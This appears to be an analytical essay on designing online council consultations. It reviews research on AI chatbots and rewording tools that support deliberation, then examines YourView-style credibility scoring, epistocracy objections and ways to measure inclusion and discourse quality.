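Li and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, followed people from their first opinion through a period of reflection and into a live discussion. The 1,173 American participants each read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, some talked with a chatbot, others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without the chatbot.

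The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. Both the chatbot and the written questions asked people to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason.

A language model scored each message in the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which rewards justification, respect and attempts to find common ground. About 62 per cent of the groups prepared by the chatbot scored above the median group that had watched the video. Groups that had reflected in writing did no better than the video groups. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it was 0.38 standard deviations.

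Gemma 4 served as both chatbot and judge, so it might have given higher scores to the kind of writing that its own questions encourage. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of a second model, also from Google, and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. This makes the result more credible, though independent human ratings of whole discussions would be better evidence.

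The discussions improved, but people's opinions moved no further.

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Average change from start to finish (7-point scale) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| How far the discussion narrowed the gap between a group's most extreme members | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The chatbot led some participants to change their minds sooner, and the others caught up after talking to people who disagreed with them. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy with opponents, and a better grasp of opponents' reasons, than those who had reflected in writing. Afterwards, the three conditions were close on most measures, although the small difference in empathy between the chatbot and written groups remained. For a council that already runs good discussions,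 the chatbot is therefore mainly useful for improving the discussions themselves.

The results for written reflection were different. People who did it rated their own understanding of the policy lower than the video group did, as Fernbach's work would predict, but they took more extreme positions. Realising how little they know evidently does not always make people more moderate. Mercier and Sperber's warning about solitary reasoning fits this result better.

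In 2025, José Ramón Enríquez and colleagues reported an experiment in which a chatbot had a more favourable effect on opinions. The chatbot asked people for arguments in support of their views and added no information of its own. Participants became less extreme and behaved in more cross-partisan ways. Their arguments did not improve, but they took other perspectives into account more. They also felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. Argument quality and open-mindedness can therefore each improve without the other, so a council that cares about both has to measure both.

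A chatbot can also prompt reflection by offering counterarguments. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), Democrats and Republicans wrote notes on political posts and could revise them after receiving AI feedback. The feedback argued against the note, rephrased it neutrally, or supported and expanded it. Other people later judged the notes' quality. As the title indicates, the researchers attribute the improvement to engagement with counterarguments. But participants learned the true source of the feedback only at the end. Residents who know that the counterarguments come from a machine may react differently, and a public body could not honestly hide this from them.

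Seven minutes is also a lot to ask of someone who visits a consultation for ten. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that thirty seconds before posting might be enough to interrupt an angry reflex. In their experiment, everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, but on an open site many residents would skip the questions.

### Stories and suggested wording

Personal stories might prompt reflection in people who do not respond to questions. In *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?*, a study of 321 college students, those who listened to five AI-generated civic stories came to view their political opponents more favourably. Versions with more descriptive and emotive language did no better. This is encouraging for Mikhaylovskaya and Rouméas's storytelling section because it suggests that residents would not need to be gifted writers. But as with the social media experiments, warmer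 feelings towards opponents do not by themselves amount to a virtue.

The council should use real stories. An invented account of a newcomer who cannot read letters from her child's school may move readers, but she cannot answer their questions or correct their mistakes. Even true stories can mislead if readers take one striking case as typical, so the site could show beside each story how many people are in the same position.

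AI rewording has a longer record. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had a language model suggest rephrasings to people discussing politics across party lines. Enríquez and colleagues report that the suggestions improved mutual understanding and made people more willing to let opponents have a say, without changing anyone's views on policy. Designers should want this result, since such a tool is meant to change the tone of a disagreement and not the positions people hold.

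The writer may not notice, however, when the software changes more than the tone. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on political questions. AI models then wrote a paragraph for each opinion, based on the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Participants could edit the result until it reflected what they thought, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and mostly in small ways. Some of the drafts may have needed no changes, but the researchers conclude that this kind of help distorts how readers see the writers and their opinions.

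Suppose the woman whose mother fell accepts a suggestion and posts, "I have some concerns about pavement maintenance." The comment is now polite, but the council no longer learns that it has ignored her street for ten years or that somebody got hurt. A safer tool would leave her text in place, mark only personal insults, and offer two or three alternatives for each. Enríquez and colleagues also recommend offering several options, because a single suggestion easily becomes the default.

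### Whether the skill outlasts the tool

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, proposes a stricter standard for all these devices in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026). The paper compares the skills of deliberation to muscles, which grow with exercise and weaken without it. It lists seven skills and, for each, contrasts uses of AI that may strengthen the skill with uses that may replace it.

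| Capacity | AI may strengthen it by | AI may replace it by |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Asking a participant what she values and where she is unsure | Telling her what she probably thinks |
| Reasoning | Turning a long briefing into audio or video | Weighing the competing views for her |
| Dialogue | Translating what others say | Drafting her contribution |
| Vulnerability (sharing feelings, tolerating conflict) | Pointing out a strong objection that the group has passed over | Softening harsh words before anyone hears them |
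| Collaboration | Drafting a summary for the group to revise | Handing the group a finished account of its own views |
| Imagination | Finding out what other places have tried | Supplying the futures to choose from |
| Facilitation | Telling a novice facilitator privately who has not spoken | Running the discussion |

The standard comes from the scientist David Krakauer, who distinguished tools by what happens when we take them away. People who have trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus is "complementary". If the skill declines without the tool, the tool is "competitive". DemocracyNext cites a 2026 study in which people used AI for only ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks and then did worse without it. Few deliberation tools have been tested this way, as the organisation admits, so most entries in the table are informed guesses.

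The chatbot in Li's experiment has passed a small part of the test, since participants discussed the policy better even though they no longer had its help. But they had just prepared that subject, so they may have had better material and no more skill. To show a lasting skill, they would have to do better on a new subject some months later, without preparation.

Whether a tool is competitive depends on which skill we ask about, as the case of translation shows. If the council switches translation off, residents will understand their neighbours' language no better than before, and some may have put off learning it because the site made that unnecessary. Translation is therefore competitive with language skills. DemocracyNext nevertheless counts it as having almost no downside, because people still have to do the deliberative work of listening, giving reasons and answering. We should apply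 the test this way to the neighbourhood session, because translation lets residents who need the language class argue for it now, and they should not have to finish the class first.

Summaries are harder to judge. People have to read a hundred comments to sort them into themes, and one facilitator told DemocracyNext that this sorting "is the heart of the process". But few residents will read that many. DemocracyNext accepts an AI's first draft if participants then question and revise it. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a citizens' assembly of 40 people worked in seven languages. A facilitator reviewed the summaries before each member received one in their own language at the end of the day. But if people seldom correct an AI's account of their own opinion, they will rarely correct its account of everyone's unless the organisers set aside time for it. A council could ask each table to find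 one thing that the summary leaves out.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues went further in 2024 with the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group write down their opinions separately. The software drafts a statement that it predicts the whole group will endorse, then revises it in response to the members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not. This is a technical success, since the aim was to produce a statement that people would endorse.

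DemocracyNext objects that members never deal with each other directly, and hardly counts the procedure as deliberation. Members avoid the discomfort of facing someone who disagrees, and so don't feel answerable to that person. The objection is sound with regard to dialogue, but it overlooks that members still have to put their own view into words and judge whether a draft is fair to it, which exercises self-reflection and some reasoning. It is unclear whether regular users would get worse at finding compromises themselves, but a council could investigate this by giving them a new dispute to resolve without the software.

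Li's later experiment, which Bakker also worked on, suggests a different role for AI, in which it withdraws before the discussion begins and the participants look for common ground themselves. A group that does want a drafted statement could use it to open a meeting, so that members still have to argue about the wording face to face.

### The objection that a council should leave character alone

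A resident who came to ask for a bench may resent the idea that the council wants to improve her. She might object that the council is manipulating her by changing her in ways that bypass her judgement, or that it is being paternalistic by deciding what is good for her. She might also object that it is violating liberal neutrality, the principle that a state should not favour one idea of the good life over others. The philosopher Fay Niker has examined whether policy can nudge citizens towards virtue at all.

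Whether a nudge is manipulative depends on whether it engages people's own thinking. *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) considered ways to stop people from reading only what agrees with them. It concluded that obscuring some search results carried risks and had unclear benefits, and that designers should instead strengthen people's skills and agency. A hidden nudge also fails Aristotle's requirement that people choose virtuous acts knowingly. A question such as "Why might a neighbour oppose this?" works only if the participant thinks about it, so it is much harder to call manipulative.

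The council can answer part of the complaint about manipulation by publishing every prompt, the chatbot's instructions and the reason for using them. But Shutaro Aoyama, who helped to develop a Japanese reflection tool, warns that publication exposes only intentional bias. The order of the questions and the wording of a summary also steer people, even when nobody intends it. In an essay that DemocracyNext quotes, Aoyama describes software that produces coherent views on a person's behalf and presents them to her as her own, which he calls "ventriloquism with good UX". In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues similarly warn that AI journals can shape how people understand themselves while appearing only to help.

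The right to decline is a second safeguard. Menon and colleagues use Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which requires that people can easily opt out. A reminder to reread a comment meets this condition, but a "Submit" button that stays hidden for three minutes does not. People may also feel unable to refuse even when the screen gives them the option. In Menon's experiment, everyone who had to say whether they wanted a reply ticked "yes", and the researchers suspect that many felt obliged to. The council should therefore make "Skip" as prominent as "Continue" and keep no record of who skipped. The most closed-minded residents will probably skip most often, which limits what prompts can achieve, but forcing them to answer would be unlikely to make them more open-minded.

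Neither safeguard settles whether the council may have such an aim. Liberals can appeal to John Rawls, from their own tradition, who wanted the state to stay neutral between ways of life but still thought it could encourage the virtues that fair cooperation requires, such as tolerance, reasonableness and a sense of fairness. These virtues favour no side in the argument about benches. The council also has a non-paternalistic reason to ask the homeowner to consider the case for a language class, because her neighbours are owed a hearing whether or not the exercise makes her a better person. Enríquez and colleagues make a related distinction between AI that enforces norms, which risks paternalism, and AI that helps people live up to norms they already accept.

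This defence justifies only some prompts. A devout resident can explain fairly why her neighbour wants shops to open on Sundays while remaining certain that they should close. The council can ask her to state her neighbour's reasons, because fair cooperation requires this. But Rawls's argument does not justify asking her how she can be sure that her faith is right, because that question favours people who hold their deepest beliefs loosely.

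A council could also bias the questions in its own favour. If it wanted to sell a playground, it could instruct its chatbot to ask opponents of the sale many hard questions and supporters few. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with an AI changed people's voting preferences. In Li's experiment, the direction of opinion change did not differ between people who used the chatbot and people who did not, which is reassuring, but only about that chatbot and those three policies. An independent body should therefore write the questions, make them equally demanding for both sides, and check whether people who answer them move towards the council's position more than people who skip them.

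## Scoring participants for virtuous behaviour

Some deliberation sites score their users. The software tracks how people behave, estimates how well they think, and gives more influence to those who do best. YourView, an Australian forum for national issues such as a carbon tax, worked this way. A resident who skips a reflective question could lose influence on such a site, whereas she would lose nothing on a site without scoring.

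YourView's founder, the philosopher Tim van Gelder, had already helped build more than half a dozen tools for deliberation. The public showed little interest in such tools, and van Gelder argues in *Cultivating Deliberation for Democracy* (2012) that they imposed too much structure. One site, TruthMapping, made people break every argument into separate premises and conclusions, and he guessed that it had only a handful of active users. He compares a good designer to a gardener, who cannot build a lettuce but can create the conditions in which it grows. YourView would therefore look like an ordinary discussion site and reward good contributions instead of prescribing their form.

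His diagnosis is plausible, but he had no comparison to support it, and he notes that most of the earlier tools had tiny budgets. The three-box comment form that Menon and colleagues tested did get people to write more arguments, but the researchers had recruited those people, who had less reason to give up than a passing visitor.

### Seven virtues and one score

Visitors to YourView could read a summary of the main arguments on an issue, vote for or against, and add a comment. The software gave each participant a credibility score, meant to show how much she was worth listening to. The score was based on seven "epistemic virtues", ways of thinking that help people gain knowledge: open-mindedness, informedness, cogency (supporting a view with good arguments and evidence), flexibility (changing one's mind when appropriate), authenticity (sincerely holding the views one states), independence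 from any group or ideology, and deliberativeness (being ready for constructive exchange).

The software inferred these virtues from a participant's own activity on the site, such as how many issues she had viewed or voted on, and from how other people responded to her. In *Can pagerank like algorithms be used to help improve democracy* (2016), van Gelder compares the score to PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it. A participant gained most from the approval of people with high credibility, particularly those who disagreed with her, so the score applied cross-group approval to people instead of proposals.

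Newcomers started with almost no credibility. Each participant's score appeared beside her username, so she gained status as it rose. She also got more space to express her views, and her votes and ratings of other people counted for more. A participant who behaved badly lost points, which reduced her visibility and influence. The Australian news site Crikey reported before the launch that readers would be able to sort comments by the commenters' scores.

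An invented example shows what heavier votes can do. A hundred people vote on whether to close a street to cars.

| | People | Weight of each vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| No | 40 | 2 | 80 |

The raw vote is 60 to 40 for closing the street, and the weighted vote is 80 to 60 against. Any weight above 1.5 for the no voters reverses the majority. With a cap of 1.4, the no side would have lost 60 to 56. Designers can't derive from the idea of open-mindedness whether an open-minded person should count for 1.4 people or for two, yet this choice decides the result.

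Van Gelder called the weighted result the group's "collective wisdom". He told Crikey that it would approximate the wisdom of Australians as a whole only to the extent that YourView's self-selected users resembled them. In *What Do We Think*, van Gelder (2011) set out an earlier plan to calculate the result from a subset of participants chosen to match the population.

### What became of YourView

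The project was active from about 2011 to 2014. Van Gelder (2016) describes its use in Fairfax Media's coverage of the 2013 federal election as its "moment of glory", and reports that the site was still online but had seen no real activity since 2014. In Club Troppo's *The middleware of democracy. Or from knowledge to wisdom* (2014), the economist Nicholas Gruen praised the idea but wrote that the site was largely inactive. Its owners had asked media companies, philanthropists, and educational and intelligence organisations for support, but had not found enough to keep it going.

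A reader of Gruen's post looked at YourView's discussion of nuclear power and found eight posts in favour and ten against, most of them superficial. One short post about ugly windmills had a score of −6. The reader concluded that it was almost certainly a joke mocking Joe Hockey, a politician who had complained about wind farms, and that raters had missed the irony.

The project ran short of money and users, which can happen to any site, so its failure doesn't show that scoring makes discussion worse. But it leaves van Gelder's argument about participation unsupported, since a site that avoided rigid rules also failed to attract a lasting crowd. Low traffic creates another problem for scoring, because a few misreadings can then determine somebody's reputation.

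### Whether activity reveals virtue

Van Gelder makes two claims for the score, and the five steps of justification are easiest to apply if we separate them. The first is that the score improves the group's verdict. Here the virtue is good thinking, the requirement is that well-considered opinions should have more influence, and the rule is to weight votes by credibility. The second is that the score improves the discussion by giving people a reason to think and write better. Both claims assume that a high score indicates virtue. The first also assumes that virtuous thinkers reach better conclusions, and the second that the easiest way to earn points is to behave well.

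It is hard to say what would disprove the claim about verdicts. In *Deliberative aggregators* (2012), van Gelder says he wanted something like a prediction market for questions whose answers nobody can check. For example, a city that closes a street will never learn what would have happened if the street had stayed open. On such questions, no verdict could prove the weights wrong. A council could still include some questions with checkable answers, such as how many passengers a trial night bus will carry in its first month. If forecasts weighted by credibility were no more accurate than a plain average, the council would have little reason to trust the weights on other questions.

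Both claims are weakest in assuming that the score indicates virtue. Van Gelder admitted that YourView had "only a rudimentary ability to discern epistemic virtues". His article doesn't match particular traces to particular virtues, so the traces in this table are illustrations.

| Virtue | A trace that might count towards it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | Approving opponents' comments | She hopes they will approve hers |
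| Informedness | Opening many issues | She clicks without reading |
| Cogency | High ratings for her arguments | She writes fluently or has many friends |
| Flexibility | Changing her vote | She wants the points |
| Authenticity | Keeping the same position | She is stubborn |
| Independence | Disagreeing with her usual allies | She enjoys provoking them |
| Deliberativeness | Writing many replies | She is quarrelling |

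Changing a vote could raise a participant's score for flexibility and lower her score for authenticity, even though she may have had excellent reasons for the change. Open-mindedness is especially hard to detect because much of it happens while people read. A homeowner who carefully studies the case for a language class and still opposes it leaves much the same record as one who opens the page but doesn't read it. Motives are also hard to see. The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini discusses the difference between arguing to win and arguing to learn, but someone who argues to win can still offer plenty of evidence and reply courteously.

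Ratings by other people might fill some of these gaps, but they can also make popular participants look virtuous. Giving more credit for opponents' approval is a sensible precaution, since it stops people from earning a high score by entertaining their own side. But opponents may approve a comment because it helps their cause. A supporter of the cycle lane who writes that her side exaggerates its benefits will please the other side whether or not she is right, while someone who presents the strongest argument against the other side may get no credit from them.

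Prejudice can enter the score in the same way. Anderson warned that people have unequal access to the markers of credibility, such as fluent prose. YourView would have added another marker, the score printed beside every username. If readers undervalue comments by people writing in a second language, those people's low scores will make their next comments less visible and their votes count for less. Ratings from people with high scores count for more, so the tastes of the first successful participants also have a lasting effect on who succeeds later.

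### Playing for points

Van Gelder expected organised groups to try to manipulate a forum like this. He thought designers could never fully prevent it but could handle it adequately, as Google does with spam. Spam is an easier problem because most recipients agree on what counts as spam, whereas residents will often disagree about whether a neighbour is open-minded or merely pretending to be.

Participants could also game the PageRank-like rule. Two friends could take opposite sides on every issue and approve each other's comments, collecting the approvals that are worth most. A participant could first vote against her real view and then switch, to appear flexible. These tricks are tedious, but an organised group could divide the work.

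Letting scores affect votes creates a worse incentive. In the street example, supporters of the closure could win without persuading anyone, by giving opponents bad ratings until the opponents' average voting weight fell below 1.5. Residents would therefore have a political reason to rate comments dishonestly, and the ratings would lose much of their value as evidence. Separating ratings from votes removes this incentive, although people could still mark down opponents out of spite.

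### Why good thinkers should not get heavier votes

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle whether better thinkers should have more power. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund introduces the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best, and he considers John Stuart Mill's version the hardest to answer. Mill wanted to give everyone at least one vote and highly educated citizens several, so that decisions would benefit from both many perspectives and superior knowledge. YourView's weights are similar, but they are based on observed behaviour instead of education.

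Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, and he accepts for the sake of argument that they would do it. He also grants that a better-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely. But he requires anyone who holds political power to be able to justify it in terms open to no qualified objection. An objection can be qualified even if it is mistaken. A reasonable doubt about somebody's supposed wisdom qualifies, but the complaint that an arrangement fails to make me king does not.

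Mill's proposal fails this requirement because the educated may share other traits that harm their judgement. Estlund imagines a society in which people who seek education are more racist than others, even after receiving it. Their prejudice might cancel out the benefit of their education. A citizen who suspects something like this does not have to prove it. If her doubt is reasonable, the claim that the educated would rule better cannot justify giving them extra power over her.

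The same doubt applies to credibility scores. In the neighbourhood where 220 tenants and 540 homeowners had registered on the council's site, tenants made up 55 per cent of the population but 29 per cent of the users. Suppose that homeowners have more free evenings, write more, and earn an average weight of 1.5, while tenants average 1. The tenants' share of the weighted vote drops to 21 per cent. They could reasonably ask whether the score measures quality of thinking or spare time.

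In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he argues that we have good reason to follow a doctor's advice, but that her right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent, and most of us have never consented to a government.

Consent makes scoring easier to defend at work. After YourView, van Gelder joined a project funded by a US intelligence research agency to build SWARM, a platform on which analysts reason together. He told GCN (2017), a government technology news site, that it would profile participants' strengths and weaknesses and help to assemble "super-teams". Analysts have taken jobs in which their employer may judge their reasoning, whereas residents' claim to a say comes from living with the decision.

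Jason Brennan takes the opposite view in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He argues that citizens have a right that political power over them be exercised competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. He accepts that epistocracy seems to fail a test like Estlund's, but thinks it less unjust than letting incompetent voters decide. Even someone persuaded by Brennan should hesitate over YourView, because it measures a person's competence by what other users think of them. A published exam on the council's budget would at least test knowledge of a definite subject.

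Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts can have authority over us only as a remedy for our own unreliability, and only if following them does not bring back very similar problems. This suggests a further difficulty for YourView, where the crowd's ratings help to identify the people whose judgement should correct the crowd's. If residents are too hasty or partisan to vote well with equal weights, they may also fail to recognise good thinkers for the same reasons.

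### Is it different when the vote is only advice?

YourView's defenders could reply that its votes bound nobody. Influence in discussion is always unequal. A neighbour who has read the budget will persuade more people than one who has not, and nobody thinks this wrongs the others. Estlund also separates discussion from the final vote, observing that a society could value everyone's contribution to a debate and still leave the decision to a few.

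The reply is right that a weighted opinion poll is less serious than a weighted election, but it leaves out a difference between persuasion and weighting. Without weighting, the neighbour who has read the budget gains influence only by convincing other people, each of whom can refuse. If she is given a weight of 2, she counts twice in the total even if she has persuaded no one about the street.

Advice can also strongly influence decisions. Van Gelder hoped that governments would respond to the public's considered opinion out of self-interest, because either side of politics could use it as a "political cudgel". If councillors hear that the "collective wisdom" opposes closing the street, they may never ask why most participants voted for it. A council that wants a weighted figure should publish it beside the raw vote, explain the weights, and give it a more neutral name.

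The other rewards are harder to defend as merely advisory, because they take effect during the discussion. A councillor who is free to ignore a weighted total still cannot consider an argument that its author had no room to make. The resident who proposes the language class may be new to the site and need more words than a practised writer, yet YourView would have given her fewer. A coverage order also departs from a simple headcount, but it does so to get small groups a hearing, whereas extra space for people with high scores favours those who are already doing well.

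### Reijers on reputation and civic virtue

Wessel Reijers, the philosopher who wrote *Technology and Civic Virtue*, asks how such systems affect citizenship. In the lecture *Civic Virtue and Digital Technology* (2024), Reijers distinguishes three conceptions of civic virtue, the virtue of a good citizen, and pairs each with a danger and a technology that approximates it.

| Civic virtue as | How people develop it | Technology | Danger |
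|---|---|---|---|
| A skill in serving the community's aims | Mutual praise and blame | Online reputation systems | Domination |
| Excellence | Practices with their own standards | Social credit | Conformism |
| Political action | Acting together in public | Open-source political platforms | Action that is no longer political |

The conception of virtue as a skill draws on Pettit's idea of an "intangible hand", in which people behave considerately because they care what their neighbours think of them, without anybody planning it. Reijers objects that online reputation systems are different because somebody designs and manages them. Whoever controls the scoring formula has power over everyone it scores. YourView made this power riskier because most of its workings were hidden from participants, who could not easily check why their scores had fallen. Publishing the formula would make the operator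 more accountable, but it would also show people how to game the score.

Social credit systems rate people's conduct as citizens and attach consequences to the rating. In GLOBALCIT's *Social Credit System*, Reijers argues that China's system does not cultivate civic virtue, for two reasons. First, someone who acts for a score is aiming at something outside the virtuous action itself. Aristotle thought that honour depends on other people's approval, so someone who acts for honour is not yet acting for the sake of living well. Second, scoring encourages people to conform, when public life should let them distinguish themselves.

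The argument about aims shows that scored behaviour is not yet virtue. But for Aristotle, practice can come before the right motive, so it matters what scoring leads people to practise. Someone who answers objections to earn points may learn to enjoy good objections, but if points come from pleasing raters, participants practise pleasing people instead. YourView tried to discourage conformity by including independence among its virtues, but participants still needed approval to score well.

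Jens van 't Klooster is less worried, and argues in Verfassungsblog's *Rewarding Virtuous Citizens* that a well-designed social credit system might make Western capitalist societies more just. He compares it with markets, which also distribute rewards, but without regard to virtue. This comparison does little to support YourView, because the alternative to weighted votes in a consultation is an equal say.

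Van 't Klooster's definition of a social credit system includes a centralised way of rating citizens' virtue from observable traits. YourView had such a rating system, but only within its own site. According to GLOBALCIT's *The Chinese Social Credit System*, social credit differs from other scores because it connects unrelated parts of life, such as jaywalking and access to train tickets, in a permanent record. In *How to Make the Perfect Citizen*, Orgad and Reijers (2021) warn that similar patterns are spreading in liberal democracies. A council that scores anything should therefore delete the scores when the consultation ends and never use them elsewhere.

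*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust* reports experiments with simulated online markets in which reputation systems reinforced general trust and trustworthiness. In a survey experiment, recalling their eBay feedback scores made participants more trusting and trustworthy. This is some evidence against the fear that scoring always corrupts motives. But people rating a comment for open-mindedness have no fact to check that is as clear as whether an eBay parcel arrived.

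### Milder rewards

A council could keep the idea of encouraging good contributions without giving anyone heavier votes.

| Reward | What the participant gains | Main risk | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Knowledge of her own habits | Feeling watched | Yes, if she asks for it |
| Badge for a specific act | Some status | People do the act for show | Yes, if the act helps anyway |
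| Scores for ideas and evidence | A better hearing for a good idea | Popular evidence wins | Yes, with equal votes |
| Moderation tools | Power over other people's posts | Insiders police outsiders | Only with strict limits |
| More space or visibility | A better hearing for herself | Newcomers go unheard | No |
| Heavier votes | More influence on the result | A minority overrules a majority | No |

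A platform might privately show a resident that she has opened twelve proposals, all from her own street. This feedback does not rate her character, and because only she sees it, she cannot impress anyone by gaming it. She should be able to switch it off, which also answers most of the complaint that it is paternalistic.

Badges work best for acts that are useful whatever the motive. If a participant earns a badge for answering ten questions about her proposal, her neighbours get their answers even if she only wanted the badge. The site's operators know far too little about participants to justify a badge for "open-mindedness". The site could show badges on a profile page instead of beside each comment, so that readers judge the comment first.

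*A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making* (Devitt, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes BetterBeliefs, a platform that scores ideas rather than voters. Participants post hypotheses, vote them up or down, attach evidence for or against them, and rate that evidence with stars. Each hypothesis has a "degree of belief" based on its votes, which all count equally. The sample figures are consistent with the correction Polis uses for small numbers of votes, under which five approvals and no rejections give 6/7, or about 0.9. A separate "weight of evidence" reflects the amount of evidence and its rated quality.

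Keeping the two numbers separate lets a council see that an idea is popular but poorly supported without discounting anybody's vote. For ideas with plenty of evidence but few believers, Devitt and colleagues suggest information campaigns, among other measures. Residents could fairly see such a campaign as propaganda if the council's own planners supplied most of the evidence. Devitt and colleagues also suggest inviting doubters to add counterevidence, which suits a public consultation better.

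Devitt and colleagues also propose software for BetterBeliefs that alerts moderators to careless voting, conformity, participants who mark down evidence against their own ideas, and employees who favour their managers' ideas. One category, "political coup", covers groups that act together for political ends, which on a council's site could include any tenants' association. Devitt and colleagues note that such coordination may be harmless if the group adds balanced evidence. They have used the platform only with closed groups, such as workshops, and acknowledge that moderators' power needs better checks.

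Reputation that unlocks moderation tools gives some participants power over others' speech, which raises a version of Estlund's question. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, gives such tools to users whose contributions have earned enough votes. Programmers can often test an answer, which ties reputation to whether answers work. On the neighbourhood site, the 120 members of the cycling club could approve one another's comments, unlock the tools first, and hide complaints about cyclists.

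A council short of moderators could avoid this by ignoring approvals. It could ask volunteers to judge twenty past comments that a mixed panel of residents had already assessed, and draw moderators by lot from those who did well. These moderators could hide a post only until staff had reviewed it, and would lose that power when the consultation closed. A resident whose post was hidden could find out who had hidden it, under which rule, and how to appeal.

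## Testing whether the design did what was claimed for it

A resident can appeal when a moderator hides her post, but one appeal reveals little about the site as a whole. The council has to test separately whether the neighbourhood session was inclusive, whether it made people reflect and whether it changed them, because a site can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

### Who took part, who wrote and who was read

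A first check on inclusion compares each group's share of participants with its share of the affected population. The tenants in the earlier example made up 29 per cent of users and 55 per cent of residents, a ratio of 0.53. For homeowners the ratio was 1.58. Raphaël Kies and Davy Janssen, who developed criteria for judging online discussions, count reading as a form of participation. In *Online Deliberative Matrix*, Kies notes that people who read without posting are by far the largest group of forum users. He would also check whether the digital divide, registration or moderation keeps other people away, and whether the host tried to reach them. A council can't rely on published tests for this, since *Reason against the machine?* found that researchers had tested their designs on a small and atypical part of the world's population.

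The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people contribute. It is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large group writes everything. Suppose four residents write 1, 1, 2 and 6 comments. The differences within the six pairs of residents are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing this by the number of people times the number of comments (4 × 10) gives 0.40.

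If four more residents read the discussion without writing, the same calculation gives 0.70. A Gini figure therefore means little unless the council states whom it counted. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.20 for the most evenly shared of 100 committee meetings in the Israeli parliament. That figure covers only the five people who spoke. Eight took part, and including the three who stayed silent raises it to 0.50. Counting everybody can also mislead. Across all 6,066 adults in Duinoord, the coefficient would be 0.99 even if the 64 commenters had written equally often, so it would mainly reflect how few people commented. The best group to count is usually everyone who opened the discussion.

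A high coefficient doesn't prove that anyone was silenced. In one of the Israeli meetings the chair spoke 60.5 per cent of the words, but he or she may have been dominating the discussion or just explaining a complicated bill. Kies recommends asking the quieter participants whether they felt others had kept them from expressing their views.

The council can calculate the same coefficient for the number of readers each proposal gets. It should also count how many people had at least one proposal they approve of near the top. One measure can improve while the other gets worse, as happens with the groups of 45, 35 and 20 if everyone reads exactly three of the thirty proposals.

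| Order | People with an approved proposal among their first three | Gini of readers across proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 45 | 0.90 |
| Coverage | 100 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled for each visitor | 72 on average | About 0.17 |

A coverage order gives everybody a proposal they approve but leaves 27 proposals unread, while shuffling spreads readers evenly across proposals but leaves about 28 people without one they approve. The number of people who get a proposal they approve is closer to what inclusion requires, because a hearing is owed to people rather than proposals. But a coverage order is designed to maximise that number, so a good result only confirms that the software works. The council still has to find out whether residents outside a group read that group's proposals.

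### Coding what people wrote

Researchers often judge reflection and dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for parliamentary debates. Coders first pick out speeches that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what to do. They then score seven things: whether the speaker could participate freely, how fully she justifies the demand, whether she appeals to the common good or a narrower interest, whether she looks for a compromise, and her respect for the groups a policy would help, other people's demands, and counterarguments.

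The index leaves out clarifying questions, so a resident who explains why the area needs a language class would score well on justification, while a neighbour who asks whether the library has a free room would receive no score. Shizgal and colleagues add that the index counts interruptions only if somebody complains, and that it has no standard way of combining its seven scores. It can also overlook intellectual humility. In the chatbot experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had admitted gaps in their knowledge while preparing scored no higher in the discussion than others, and slightly lower on justification.

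A score on its own is also hard to interpret. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, point out that researchers have not established what counts as high or low quality. A council can therefore use the index to compare two versions of its site, but not to claim that the site is deliberative.

Janssen and Kies's Online Deliberative Matrix covers more, and combines reading the posts with asking the people.

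| Aspect | Criteria | How to check them |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible in the discussion | Inclusion, equal voice, reciprocity, justification | Access and rules; posts per person; replies; reasons given |
| What participants intend | Reflexivity, empathy, sincerity | Surveys and interviews, including with silent readers; insults; inconsistencies |
| What comes of it | Plurality, external impact | Range of opinions and people; ideas that decision-makers took up |

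The matrix gives reasons based on personal experience the same standing as reasons based on facts, which avoids the slant that Lynn Sanders criticised. It also requires caution in interpreting missing replies, since people who agree may stay silent.

Kies objects to measuring reflexivity by counting changes of opinion, since people can weigh an argument carefully and still reject it. They can also change their opinions without reflecting on opposing views. In Li's experiment, members of groups that began entirely on one side became more extreme during the discussion, from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while members of mixed groups barely changed.

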